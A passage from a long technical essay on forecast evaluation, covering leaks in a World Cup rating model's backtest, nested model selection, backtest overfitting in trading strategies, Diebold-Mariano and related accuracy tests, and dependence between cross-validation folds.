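The paper's results make that explanation harder to accept. The paper fitted a standard time-series model to the monthly ratings of 47 qualified teams, and for 30 of them the software's selected model was a random walk, in which past changes do not help to predict the next one. Replacing current ratings with forecast ratings also left the RPS almost unchanged, at 0.213 instead of 0.212. It would be surprising if using the same history in another way lowered the RPS by about 40%.

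The forecasts for 2026 provide a separate test, because the paper's data stop ten days before the tournament and the ratings cannot contain its results. The paper gives SIR and SAVE probabilities for all 72 group matches. Scores for the first 48 are in Diario Jaén's *Repase todos los resultados del Mundial 2026, día a día* (2026), although it reverses the score of Croatia's 1–0 win over Panama. The final group tables determine who won the other 24. The goals in those tables add up to 215, the total reported by 相 (2026) in *FIFA World Cup group stage in numbers*.

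| Forecast | RPS, 2018 and 2022 | Correct picks | RPS, 2026 group stage | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating histories, SIR | 0.127 | 69% | 0.184 | 57% |
| Rating histories, SAVE | 0.127 | 68% | 0.184 | 54% |
| Current or forecast rating (seven models) | 0.209–0.219 | 51–55% | – | – |
| One third for each outcome | about 0.24 | – | 0.231 | – |

In 2026, the rating histories improved on equal chances by about 20%, a respectable result but less than half the improvement in the backtest. The 2026 figures differ from the backtest in that they leave out the knockout matches and cover a larger field of 48 teams. Both differences should have made the matches easier to forecast, since knockout opponents tend to be closer in strength and a larger field has more mismatches. Chance is also a weak explanation, because the gap between the two scores is 0.057, while the standard error of the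 2026 score is about 0.015 if the matches are treated as independent.

Another comparison does not need any results. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, the expected RPS of a match is

½ [h(1 − h) + a(1 − a)]

where h and a are the probabilities that the first and second team win. Averaged over the 72 SIR forecasts, this is 0.191. The model should have expected to pick 40 results correctly, and it picked 41. Its probabilities for 2026 were therefore about as confident as they should have been, and nowhere near confident enough for a score of 0.127. An expected score that low would require, for example, a favourite with a 76% chance of winning in every match, whereas the average favourite in the SIR forecasts had 56%. Something made the same method either much more confident or much luckier in 2018 and 2022.

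A leak through the monthly ratings would be consistent with all of this, but so would some other difference between the backtest and forecast programs. The paper's tables for 2026 are also inconsistent. The SIR match probabilities give the United States a 15% chance of beating Paraguay, 12% against Australia and 8% against Turkey. If matches are independent, as in the paper's simulation, the team would have a 39% chance of getting at least two points, yet the table of stage probabilities gives it a 66% chance of reaching the knockout rounds. That table's caption refers to "corrected" models, so the two tables may come from different versions. The United States beat Paraguay and Australia, which worsened the SIR forecasts' score, but their RPS is still 0.175 without the team's three matches.

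Anyone with the code could settle the question quickly by comparing the June 2018 ratings that the model used for the opening match with the ratings on 13 June, the day before it was played. Russia beat Saudi Arabia 5–0. If the two teams had started level, the formula would have widened the gap between them by 120 points, so the comparison would show whether the model's ratings already included the result. Until someone checks, the 0.127 should not count as evidence that rating histories are worth so much.

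### Checks a reader can run

Comparing a model with a strong benchmark is the easiest check, because it often needs only the published scores. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend starting with the forecast that repeats the last observation, or the same season's last observation for seasonal data. No method can truly beat the last-observation forecast on a random walk. They say stock prices, wind speed and wind power are close to random walks, so a decomposition model that halves the error of a wind forecast is a reason to check how its inputs were prepared. They also warn against judging forecasts by eye. On a plot, a forecast that repeats yesterday's value seems to follow the actual series closely, because viewers notice the small horizontal distance between the lines more than the vertical distance, which is the error.

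Beating a strong benchmark by a wide margin is a reason to look for a leak, but it doesn't prove there is one. The check can also miss small leaks, because a poor model with a leak may score about the same as a good model without one.

A forecaster can locate the source by delaying the inputs one at a time. The forecaster moves one input back by one period, so that each row contains the previous period's value, then refits the model, repeats the test, and looks for an input whose delay makes the score much worse. For the baker with the centred three-day mean, using yesterday's smoothed value in place of today's raises the error from 0.67 to 1.00. The entire advantage disappears because yesterday's smoothed value uses data only up to today.

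Using older inputs makes forecasts less accurate even when the inputs contain no future information. When sales on successive days correlate at 0.8, forecasting tomorrow's sales from yesterday's instead of today's raises the error from 0.36 to 0.59. The loss in accuracy therefore has to be compared with how fast the input normally goes out of date. Daily sales go out of date quickly, but a national team's rating usually changes little in a month without matches. If the World Cup model lost most of its advantage when its history ended a month earlier, it would make sense to check the newest rating for future information.

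Rebuilding the inputs at one past origin takes more work but gives the clearest answer:

1. Choose an origin and save the inputs and the forecast that the program produced for it.
2. Delete every observation that became available after that origin, and restore the figures that have since been revised.
3. Run the whole preparation again from the raw data.
4. Compare the two sets of inputs. Any difference that is not due to random settings in the software comes from later information.

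An origin near the middle of a month is better than one on the last day, because the program may mistakenly use end-of-month figures, and a check on the last day would miss this mistake. An origin just before a large change, such as the opening of a rival bakery, also makes a leak easier to see, because the later data differ most from the earlier data.

Someone who can run the program but not read its code can do a rougher version. Instead of deleting the later observations, they replace them with absurd values, such as sales of a million loaves a day, and run the program again. The forecast at the chosen origin should not change. A single run detects centred averages, whole-series scaling and month-end values, but not revised figures, which are in the rows before the origin.

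## Tuning and choosing a model without spoiling the test

Even when no input contains future information, a forecaster can spoil a test by using it to choose a model. Suppose 20 models are equally good, and each one's average RPS has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.003. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be 1.87 standard deviations, or 0.0056, better than the models' true score, but the winner will do no better than the rest on new matches. That illusory advantage is larger than the 0.0042 gap between the combined EURO model and the bookmakers.

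Models tested on the same matches usually have correlated errors, because an upset worsens nearly all their scores. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the shared part moves all the scores together and doesn't affect which model wins. The part that differs has a standard error of 0.003√(1 − ρ), so the winner's apparent advantage is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent.

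| Models tried | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0035 | 0.0025 | 0.0011 |
| 20 | 0.0056 | 0.0040 | 0.0018 |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.0053 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000 | 0.0097 | 0.0069 | 0.0031 |

If the models do differ in skill, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ, and the errors in their measured scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. On average, the real share of the lead is then τ²/(τ² + σ²). With τ = 0.001 and σ = 0.003, the best of 20 models is expected to lead the average by 0.0059, of which only 0.0006 is real. Picking the winner is still the right decision, but it is a mistake to report its winning score as an estimate of its accuracy.

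### Choosing inside the test

A nested test avoids this by making the choice part of the method under test. In a forward test, the forecaster does the following at each origin:

1. Score every candidate in an inner forward test that uses only data up to the origin.
2. Choose the candidate with the best inner score and refit it to all data up to the origin.
3. Forecast the next outcome and score the forecast.

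Suppose the baker is choosing between repeating the last outcome, the three-fair mean and the expanding mean. The three middle columns give each rule's mean squared error in the inner test.

| Fair to forecast | Inner test | Last outcome | Three-fair mean | Expanding mean | Squared error of the chosen rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fair 4 | 9.00 | **4.00** | 4.00 | 11.11 |
| 6 | Fairs 4–5 | **6.50** | 7.56 | 8.13 | 1.00 |
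| 7 | Fairs 4–6 | **4.67** | 8.74 | 10.23 | 4.00 |
| 8 | Fairs 4–7 | **4.50** | 9.33 | 14.35 | 1.00 |

The nested score is 4.28. Repeating the last outcome would have scored 2.50 on the same four fairs, but before fair 5 the baker had no reason to prefer it. The other two rules were tied, and the baker happened to pick the three-fair mean. For fair 9, the baker runs the inner test once more, on fairs 4 to 8, and again chooses to repeat the last outcome.

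This nesting takes almost no extra computing, because a candidate's forecast of fair 4 is the same in all four inner tests, so the baker can save and reuse it. If the horizon is longer than one period, the inner test must leave out forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown at the origin.

In a leave-one-event-out test, the inner folds also leave out whole events. To forecast EURO 2012, the forecaster leaves out 2004, 2008, 2016 and 2020 in turn, fits the model with each setting to the remaining three championships, and chooses the setting with the best average score. The forecaster then refits the model with that setting to all four and forecasts 2012. With 20 settings and five championships, this takes 200 inner fits rather than 400, because holding out 2012 and then 2008 leaves the same training data as holding out 2008 and then 2012.

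Tuning may select different settings in different outer folds. This isn't an error, but wide variation suggests that the data provide little evidence about which setting is best.

| Step | Forward test at origin t | Leave-one-event-out, event k held out |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale and select inputs for an inner fit | Training data of that inner fit | Training events of that inner fit |
| Choose penalty, window length or half-life | Inner forecasts with outcomes known by t | Inner forecasts of the other events |
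| Choose combination weights | The same inner forecasts | The same inner forecasts |
| Repeat input selection and fit the chosen model | All data up to t | All events except k |
| Score | The outcome after t | Event k |

Forecasters often select inputs once, before cross-validation, instead of repeating the selection on each training set. Suppose the baker has 50 days of sales and 100 candidate inputs, none of which predicts sales. By chance, the strongest will have a correlation with sales of about 0.38. If the baker picks it using all 50 days and then runs leave-one-out, the input will seem to reduce the squared error by about a tenth.

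Combination weights should come from inner held-out forecasts. Basing them on how well each model fits its training data would favour the most flexible model. They should not come from the outer forecasts either, although the EURO study chose its weights that way.

Nesting keeps model selection from inflating the reported score, but the selection can still use data inefficiently. *on inefficiency of pseudo out of sample* (2017), a post on Francis Diebold's blog, discusses a proof that choosing inputs by expanding-window or split-sample tests wastes information. Bagging, which repeats the choice on many resampled versions of the data and averages the forecasts, can recover much of the loss. A forecaster can test bagging by running the whole procedure inside each outer fold.

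### Searching over the design of the test

A forecaster can keep the model fixed and still search, by trying different dates for the first forecast. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, studied a comparison between a benchmark regression and a larger one with extra inputs, both refitted in an expanding window. Their statistic is the benchmark's total squared error minus the larger model's, divided by the noise variance. If there is one extra input and it is useless, then in a long record with constant noise variance the statistic is distributed as

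√(1 − ρ) (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln ρ

Here ρ is the share of the record before the first forecast, and Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The average is ln ρ, which is negative because the larger model estimates a coefficient whose true value is zero. It is −2.3 if forecasting starts after a tenth of the record but only −0.1 if it starts after nine tenths. The useless input therefore lowers the total error in about 8% of records with the early start and about 35% with the late one.

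A significance test can allow for this if the forecaster fixes the split in advance. The table shows how often the test wrongly favours the larger model when the forecaster instead tries every split from 10% to 90% of the record and reports the most favourable result.

| Intended error rate | One useless input | Five useless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | nearly 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

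Searching for the best split point produces false positives mostly when the splits are late. With one useless input, searching only between 80% and 90% of the record raises a 5% false positive rate above 10%. Moving the split from 80% to 90% removes half the test outcomes, while moving it from 10% to 20% removes only a ninth, so late splits give the forecaster more nearly independent chances of a false positive. A real improvement is also easier to detect with an early split, which is a good reason to start testing early even though the first models will have little training data.

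To correct for the search, Hansen and Timmermann compare the smallest p-value over all the splits with a stricter threshold. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the extra inputs were useless. With one extra input, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to keep the error rate at 5%. They applied this correction to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. The gap in yields between risky and safe corporate bonds seemed to predict returns if the test began between the early 1950s and early 1970s, but its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which is not significant after the correction. The dividend yield remained significant, with a smallest p-value below 0.1%.

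Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, found a similar problem with rolling windows. In simulations with 200 observations, reporting the best result from all window lengths between 30 and 170 raised a 5% error rate to between 17.5% and 25.3%, depending on the type of test. Trying just five lengths raised it to at least about 13%. They recommend calculating the test statistic for every window in a wide range, taking the largest or the average, and using critical values that allow for the search. For a two-sided comparison of two models, neither of which contains the other, the largest statistic must exceed 2.75 instead of the usual 1.96.

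A test that uses the largest statistic across window sizes can also find real predictability that a single window would miss. In one simulation, an extra input improved forecasts for the first 80 observations and then stopped helping. This test detected the improvement 94% of the time. A test with a single 20-observation window detected it 93% of the time, but one with a 120-observation window detected it only 21% of the time, because its first forecast came after the input had stopped helping. When Rossi and Inoue re-examined models of exchange rates, they found more evidence of predictability, mostly at shorter windows, than an earlier study that used a fixed ten-year window.

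Neither correction accounts for a forecaster who also searched over models. Hansen and Timmermann hold the model fixed, and Rossi and Inoue warn that someone may have picked the best country-model pairs. Even a forecaster who tries only one split may have chosen it because other researchers reported good results with it.

### Backtest overfitting in finance

Selection is an especially serious problem for investors because they can test thousands of trading strategies on one price history. They usually grade a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above a safe rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A higher ratio is better. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) approximates the best annual Sharpe ratio among N useless strategies over y years as the expected maximum of N standard normal values, divided by √y. Over five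 years, the best of 20 useless strategies should have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.84, and the best of 1,000 about 1.45.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on 1,000 days of random-walk prices. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search put the chance of a true ratio below zero at less than 1%. They propose a measure of how often such a search goes wrong:

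1. Make a table with a row for each day and a column for the returns of every strategy tried.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of blocks, usually 16.
3. Choose half the blocks, find the strategy that did best in them, and rank it against the others on the remaining half.
4. Repeat this for every way of choosing half the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of these splits in which the winner performs worse than the median strategy on the other half. The PBO was 55% for the random walk. After Bailey and colleagues added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best Sharpe ratio was 1.54 and the PBO fell to 13%.

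They also simulated groups of strategies in which at most one had any skill.

| Sharpe ratio of the best strategy | 100 strategies, 1,000 days | 200 strategies, 1,000 days | 100 strategies, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 1 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.4–0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0–0.04 |

The direction of these results is right, but the PBO values are too high for real strategies. Bailey and colleagues adjusted each useless strategy's returns so that its Sharpe ratio over the whole record was exactly zero. A good first half therefore had to be followed by a bad second half, much as holding out a high outcome lowers the training mean in leave-one-out. Without the adjustment, a useless strategy that won the first half would fall below the median in the second only about half the time. The PBO in the first column would be about 0.5 instead of 1 with no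 skilled strategy, and about 0.44 instead of 0.7–0.8 with a skilled strategy whose Sharpe ratio is 1.

They checked the method by comparing its PBO with an estimate from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima. The two estimates differed by 2.1 percentage points on average and 9.9 at most, and direct simulation agreed closely with the theory. But all three calculations use the same adjusted returns, so their agreement doesn't resolve this objection.

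*Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the overlap between splits. Two randomly chosen halves share half their blocks on average, so 12,870 splits contain far less information than as many independent tests. Bailey and colleagues put the standard error of the PBO below 0.0045, but that calculation treats the splits as independent. The real uncertainty comes from having only one price history, and more splits can't reduce it.

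The PBO also depends on which trials are included. Leaving out failures makes it too low, and so does adding strategies that were bound to fail, because they lower the median. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of trading strategies proposed by a language model, logs every trial automatically and gives each one a column. When a search learns from its earlier attempts, Bailey and colleagues would include only the end result, because the intermediate steps are not serious candidates. Both approaches are reasonable, so a researcher could log every trial and calculate the PBO with and without the intermediate steps.

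A high PBO doesn't prove that the strategies are bad, because the winner among equally good ones will often fall below the median. Bailey and colleagues also warn against choosing a strategy by its PBO, since that would create a new target to overfit. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) suggests a different check, running the whole search on artificial data with nothing to predict. If the search still finds significant forward results, it is at fault.

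**Combinatorial purged cross-validation** refits the models for each split, whereas the PBO calculation only re-ranks their recorded returns. The researcher divides the record into blocks, holds out several at a time in every possible combination, and purges the training data. With six blocks and two held out, there are 15 splits and each block is tested five times, so the researcher can assemble five complete backtests, called paths. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) holds out eight of ten blocks, which gives 45 splits and 36 paths. It also tunes within each split, using the last 20% of the training set to decide when to stop training.

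All the paths contain the same outcomes, so a fixed rule with nothing to fit would have the same score on every path. The spread between paths therefore shows how much the score depends on the training data, not how much it depends on luck in the outcomes. Most of the models also train on data from after the test period, so the method is no safer than other cross-validation when markets change.

### A final untouched period or event

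Nested tests still fail if the forecaster looks at the outer score, adds a new candidate and runs the test again. To avoid this, the forecaster can set aside the latest period or event before starting, make every choice without it, and then score the chosen model on it once. This estimate is free of selection optimism however many trials the search took, even if nobody counted them.

A held-out test gives an unbiased score only once. If the forecaster sees a poor score, changes the model and reports the better of the two results, the reported score will be too good by 0.56 standard errors on average, assuming the errors in the two scores are independent. Publishing a result only if the score is good has a similar effect.

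Bailey and colleagues raise three serious objections to holding out the latest data for a final test: researchers already know what happened in that period, short records leave too few observations for a reliable answer, and the model can't be trained on the most relevant data. They also object that the method ignores how many strategies were tried, but that matters only if more than one of them reaches the final test.

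With only five championships, setting aside EURO 2020 for the final test removes a large share of the data, 51 of the 195 matches. In a nested leave-one-event-out test on the other four, each inner model is trained on only two championships, which can mean as few as 62 matches. If all five are used, each inner model is trained on three championships, with at least 93 matches.

The final score would also be noisy. If single-match scores vary as much as they did in the 2026 World Cup group stage, the average RPS over 51 matches has a standard error of about 0.018, even if the matches are treated as independent. That error is small enough to detect a fault as large as the 0.057 gap in the World Cup forecast, but far too large to confirm an improvement of 0.004. With so few events, it makes more sense to use all five in the nested test and reserve the next tournament as the untouched one, publishing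 the forecasts before it starts.

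## How far a difference in scores can be trusted

The combined EURO model's average RPS was 0.0042 worse than the bookmakers' over 195 matches. To judge whether chance could explain that gap, a forecaster needs its standard error, which is roughly how much the average gap would vary from one such set of matches to another. The forecaster calculates it from the difference between the two scores in each match, which removes the noise they share.

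### Matches in the same tournament

Score differences within a tournament can still be correlated. If model B gives draws a higher probability than model A does, B will gain in many matches of a tournament with a lot of draws. Suppose each of m differences has a variance of s² and every pair has a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then

(s²/m) [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. The five championships had 39 matches each on average, so a correlation r of 0.02 gives a design effect of 1 + 38 × 0.02 = 1.76. The 195 matches then count as about 111 independent ones, and a lead that seemed to be two standard errors is only 1.5. If r is 0.05, the matches count as about 67.

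Longer tournaments help less than their number of matches suggests, because no tournament can count as more than 1/r independent matches, or 50 if r is 0.02. With the same r, the 104 matches of a 48-team World Cup count as 34 independent matches, while two average EUROs, with 78 matches in total, count as 44.

A forecaster could estimate r and correct for it, but five tournaments are too few for that. If the true design effect is 1.76 and tournament averages are normally distributed, an estimate based on the spread of five averages has a 95% range of about 0.2 to 4.9. A simpler solution is to average the differences within each tournament and treat each average as one observation. Suppose model A's score minus model B's is 0.004, −0.002, 0.006, 0.001 and 0.003 in five tournaments. The mean is 0.0024 in B's favour and the standard deviation is 0.00305, so

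t = 0.0024 / (0.00305/√5) = 1.76

Five observations leave 4 degrees of freedom, so the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 2.78 instead of the 1.96 used for large samples. The 95% interval runs from about −0.0014 to 0.0062, so B could be slightly worse than A, or better by more than the bookmakers' lead over the EURO model.

Five events can rarely settle a question like this. If the true mean and standard deviation match these estimates, the forecaster needs about 15 championships, which take place every four years, for an 80% chance of a significant result. A test that counts only which model scored better in each championship is even weaker. If B scored better in all five, the two-sided p-value would still be 6.25%.

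### Forecasts in time order

Daily or monthly forecasts may have no natural events to average over, but their score differences can still be correlated. Economists usually use a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. If d̄ is the average of n score differences and h is the horizon, the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. V is called the long-run variance. The sum stops at h − 1 because good forecasts made h or more periods apart should have unrelated errors.

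For example, the baker might compare two fixed forecasts of total sales over the next three days, 40 dozen and 42 dozen. The difference in their squared errors rises and falls with the total. If daily sales are independent, the overlapping totals have a correlation of 2/3 when forecast one evening apart and 1/3 when forecast two evenings apart. V is then three times γ₀, so 300 evenings provide as much information as 100 independent ones.

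The original test compares DM with a normal distribution, which works poorly in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies to forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation. It multiplies DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. At a horizon of one, this is exactly the ordinary t-test. For the five tournaments, the uncorrected DM is 1.97, which just passes the threshold of 1.96, while the corrected value is 1.76, well short of 2.78. At a horizon of 12, the factor is 0.94 with 204 forecasts, about the number in *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of machine-learning forecasts that uses the same correction. With 25 forecasts it is 0.54.

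Testing for a difference in accuracy remains difficult at long horizons. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes an R package for these tests, simulated pairs of rolling-window forecasts with equal expected accuracy. The table shows how often one version of the test wrongly found a difference when each model was fitted to 25 observations. The intended rate was 5%.

| Number of forecasts | Horizon 1 | Horizon 3 | Horizon 12 |
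|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.1% | 11.1% | 33.9% |
| 75 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 14.8% |
| 175 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 5.3% | 5.7% |

Much of the trouble comes from estimating V. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so if the formula included every possible lag, the estimate would be zero. When h is a large share of n, the formula includes many of those lags, and the estimate can be far too small. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that it is often negative, in which case DM cannot be computed. The Newey–West estimator, a common remedy, gives longer lags less weight and cannot be negative. Coroneo and Iacone (2015), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, also replace the usual thresholds with ones that allow for the uncertainty in V, and report correct error rates even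 in small samples.

Averaging over longer periods can remove much of the autocorrelation in score differences. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) averages the daily differences in squared error within each month and tests the single series of monthly averages, which has little autocorrelation left. This is the event-level test with each month treated as an event.

### When more forecasts do not help

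A difference in scores can mislead even when n is large if only a few outcomes are informative. Suppose strong favourites lose 3% of their matches. Model A predicts a 1% chance of defeat and model B predicts the correct 3%. Under log loss, A scores 0.02 better than B whenever the favourite avoids defeat and 1.10 worse when it doesn't. There is a 22% chance that 50 such matches contain no upset. A then beats B by the same amount in every match, so the estimated variance is zero and the DM statistic is infinite in favour of A, the worse model.

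*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that when the expected number of rare outcomes is small, any test that keeps to its stated error rate has almost no power. The DM test's extra rejections are therefore errors. In the paper's simulations of 99% intervals with 250 observations, the DM test favoured the narrower interval in 12% of samples. The number of informative outcomes is a better guide to how far a difference in scores can be trusted than the number of forecasts.

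Occasional enormous losses cause a related problem. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) compares two ways of forecasting the size of extreme financial losses, one based on a rolling window and the other on a model of changing volatility. The score differences were sometimes so large that their variance appeared to be infinite. In simulations with skewed differences of this kind, the DM test gave too many false positives even with 5,000 or more observations. A test that takes its thresholds from subsamples of the data had error rates closer to those intended.

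Pooling forecasts from overlapping origins can also produce implausibly large statistics. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) tests a repair to models that forecast many related series, and reports DM values between 57 and 251 for one-step forecasts. Taken literally, these values would all but rule out chance. The paper sensibly treats them only as a check on the size of the effect, because forecasts from overlapping origins are not independent. The repaired models scored better at every origin, which is stronger evidence, but the overlap weakens that too.

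All these calculations also assume that the average difference is stable. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) lists stationary, weakly dependent differences among the key assumptions of the DM test. If one of the baker's formulas is gradually becoming less accurate relative to the other, the differences drift, and their average may not describe any period well, especially the next one.

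### What refitting adds

The DM test takes the forecasts as given, which suits forecasts made without a fitted model, such as two bakers' guesses. With fitted models, errors in the coefficients carry over from one forecast origin to the next, because neighbouring fits share most of their training data. In 1996, Kenneth West derived a variance that allows for this. As Clark and McCracken set it out, it has three parts: the long-run variance if the true coefficients were known, a term for the error in estimating them, and a term for the covariance between the two. The window scheme determines how much the second and third parts count. The table gives the weight on estimation error.

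| Forecasts per initial training observation | Expanding window | Rolling window | Fitted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 4.00 |

If a model is fitted only once, any chance error in its coefficients affects every forecast, so averaging over more forecasts does not remove it. Refitting the model as new data arrive limits this error.

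The forecaster can ignore the extra terms if there are few forecasts relative to the training data. The terms are zero if the forecaster uses least squares to fit two models, neither of which contains the other, and scores them by squared error. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise squared error, and near a minimum, small changes in the coefficients hardly affect the expected score. This argument does not automatically apply to a model fitted by one criterion and scored by another, such as a football model fitted to goals and scored by RPS.

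West's formula fails when one model is the other plus some extra inputs. If the extra inputs are useless, their true coefficients are zero, and the two models make identical forecasts at the true coefficients. Every score difference is then zero, and so is the variance in the denominator. In practice, estimating those coefficients adds error to the larger model's forecasts, so it tends to score worse. A forecaster who applies the usual DM threshold will therefore often miss inputs that do help.

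Clark and McCracken derived the correct distributions for this case. They also developed statistics that ask whether adding some of the larger model's forecast to the smaller one's would reduce the error, which can be true even if the larger model scores worse by itself. Where no table of thresholds applies, they use a bootstrap. For forecasts one step ahead, it works like this:

1. Fit both models to the whole record. Keep the smaller model's fitted values and the larger model's residuals.
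2. Multiply each residual by a random draw from a standard normal distribution and add it to the fitted value. This makes an artificial record in which the extra inputs are useless.
3. Run the complete forward test on the artificial record and save the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The real result is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of the artificial ones.

**Testing the method as used.** An input can have a real effect and still make forecasts worse, because its coefficient has to be estimated. Suppose adding temperature to the baker's formula would lower the expected squared error by 1% of the noise variance if the baker knew the true coefficient. Estimating it from n days adds about 1/n of the noise variance. With 50 days, estimation adds 2%, so the baker should leave temperature out. With 400 days, it adds 0.25%, so the baker should include it. West's approach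 tests whether temperature would help if the coefficient were known, but the baker needs to know whether it helps when the coefficient is estimated from the available data.

*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) addresses the second question. It compares forecasting methods, each made up of a model, a way of fitting it and a training window, and includes estimation error in the hypothesis being tested. The theory requires the window to stay below some fixed length while the number of forecasts grows. Estimation error then never disappears, so the test also works when one model contains another, for Bayesian methods and for data whose distribution changes. The limit on window length rules out an expanding window, under which estimation error would eventually vanish. A forecaster can still calculate the statistic for an expanding window, but this theory does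 not justify the result.

Forecasters can also use their test to check whether today's information predicts which method will do better next. In the simplest version for one-step forecasts, the forecaster regresses the score differences on variables known at each origin, such as the previous difference, and multiplies the regression's R² by the number of forecasts. If the result is large, switching between methods may improve the forecasts. The baker might find that one formula does better in wet weeks, even though the two are equally accurate on average. In a 2003 version of the paper, Giacomini and White applied the test to US data on 146 monthly variables. For price indexes, they could not distinguish three elaborate methods from a simple autoregression, while for measures of real activity a Bayesian method seemed best.

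The conditional hypothesis, however, is very strict. Under squared error, two different forecasts have equal expected accuracy only if the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. If one formula forecasts 10 dozen and the other 12, expected sales must be 11, and the same must hold every evening as both forecasts change. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, examine what this requires when both models use rolling windows. There is no reason to expect sales to follow the midpoint of two forecasts, so the hypothesis will usually be false for two different methods. Equal accuracy on average is a more plausible hypothesis, and the forecaster can test it with the same framework by leaving out the conditioning variables.

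### Folds that share training data

The t-test on five tournaments accounts for correlation within each tournament, but the five averages aren't independent if they come from a leave-one-event-out test. Any two folds share three of their four training tournaments, and each held-out tournament is also used to train the models for the other four.

For K-fold cross-validation on n independent observations in folds of size m, the variance of the average score is

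(1/n) [σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ]

where σ² is the variance of one score, ω is the covariance between two scores in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between scores in different folds. If γ is zero, this is the design-effect formula with r = ω/σ². But γ has a large multiplier. With five folds of 39 matches, ω at 2% of σ² and γ at just 0.5%, the bracket grows from 1.76σ² to 2.54σ², and the 195 matches count as 77.

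Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula can estimate this variance without bias for every possible distribution. The data provide three useful averages: of the squared scores, of products of scores within a fold, and of products between folds. The expected value of each includes the square of the true mean score. To match the variance formula, the averages need weights of 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1, but the squared mean cancels only if the weights add up to 0. We therefore can't tell from a single record whether the true mean is high or a shared error raised every score. The result also applies to score differences and to leave-one-out, and repeating the test with new random folds doesn't help, because the record is the same.

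The size of the problem depends on the model and the data. In simulations of least-squares regression with 30 inputs, Bengio and Grandvalet found that γ contributed a lot in small samples and much less in large ones, where every fold produced nearly the same model. When the data contained outliers, γ contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 observations per coefficient. The problem may be fairly small for a football model with few coefficients and many matches, but it is probably serious for a flexible model trained on four tournaments.

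Bates and colleagues tested the usual confidence intervals for a cross-validated error. With 90 observations and 1,000 inputs, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. To correct this, they hold out a fold, run cross-validation on the rest, and compare the estimated error with the actual error on the held-out fold. After subtracting the noise in that fold's average, they use the remaining squared difference to measure how inaccurate cross-validation is. They call this nested cross-validation, but here it is used to measure uncertainty, not to tune a model. It gave intervals with close to the right coverage in many of their examples, but it assumes independent observations.

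Most researchers ignore the dependence between folds. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed papers from journals with an impact factor of at least 15. Of 1,875 papers that compared models, 1,008 did not clearly report any test or interval. Many others described their procedure too vaguely or did not use results from individual folds. Of the remaining 210 studies, 204 (97%) used tests that assume independent folds. The share was no lower in journals with stricter policies or in studies that shared their data and code. The 97% applies only to studies that described their tests clearly, but there is little reason to expect better statistics from the rest.

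Zeng and colleagues made two copies of a data set, scrambled the same share of labels at random in each, and trained the same algorithm on both. The two models had equal expected accuracy, so a test should have found a difference 5% of the time.

| Test on ten-fold cross-validation | False positives |
|---|---|
| Paired t-test, one run | about 19% |
| Paired t-test, 30 repeated runs | 77% |

Repeating cross-validation makes the average score more stable, but a t-test treats the 300 fold results as independent observations. With enough repetitions, almost any chance difference in the record becomes statistically significant. On one data set, testing individual cases instead of fold averages raised the false positive rate for a single run from 24% to 38%. The exact rates may not carry over to other comparisons, because two real models are usually tested against the same labels, but Zeng and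 colleagues found the same pattern with a second simulation design.

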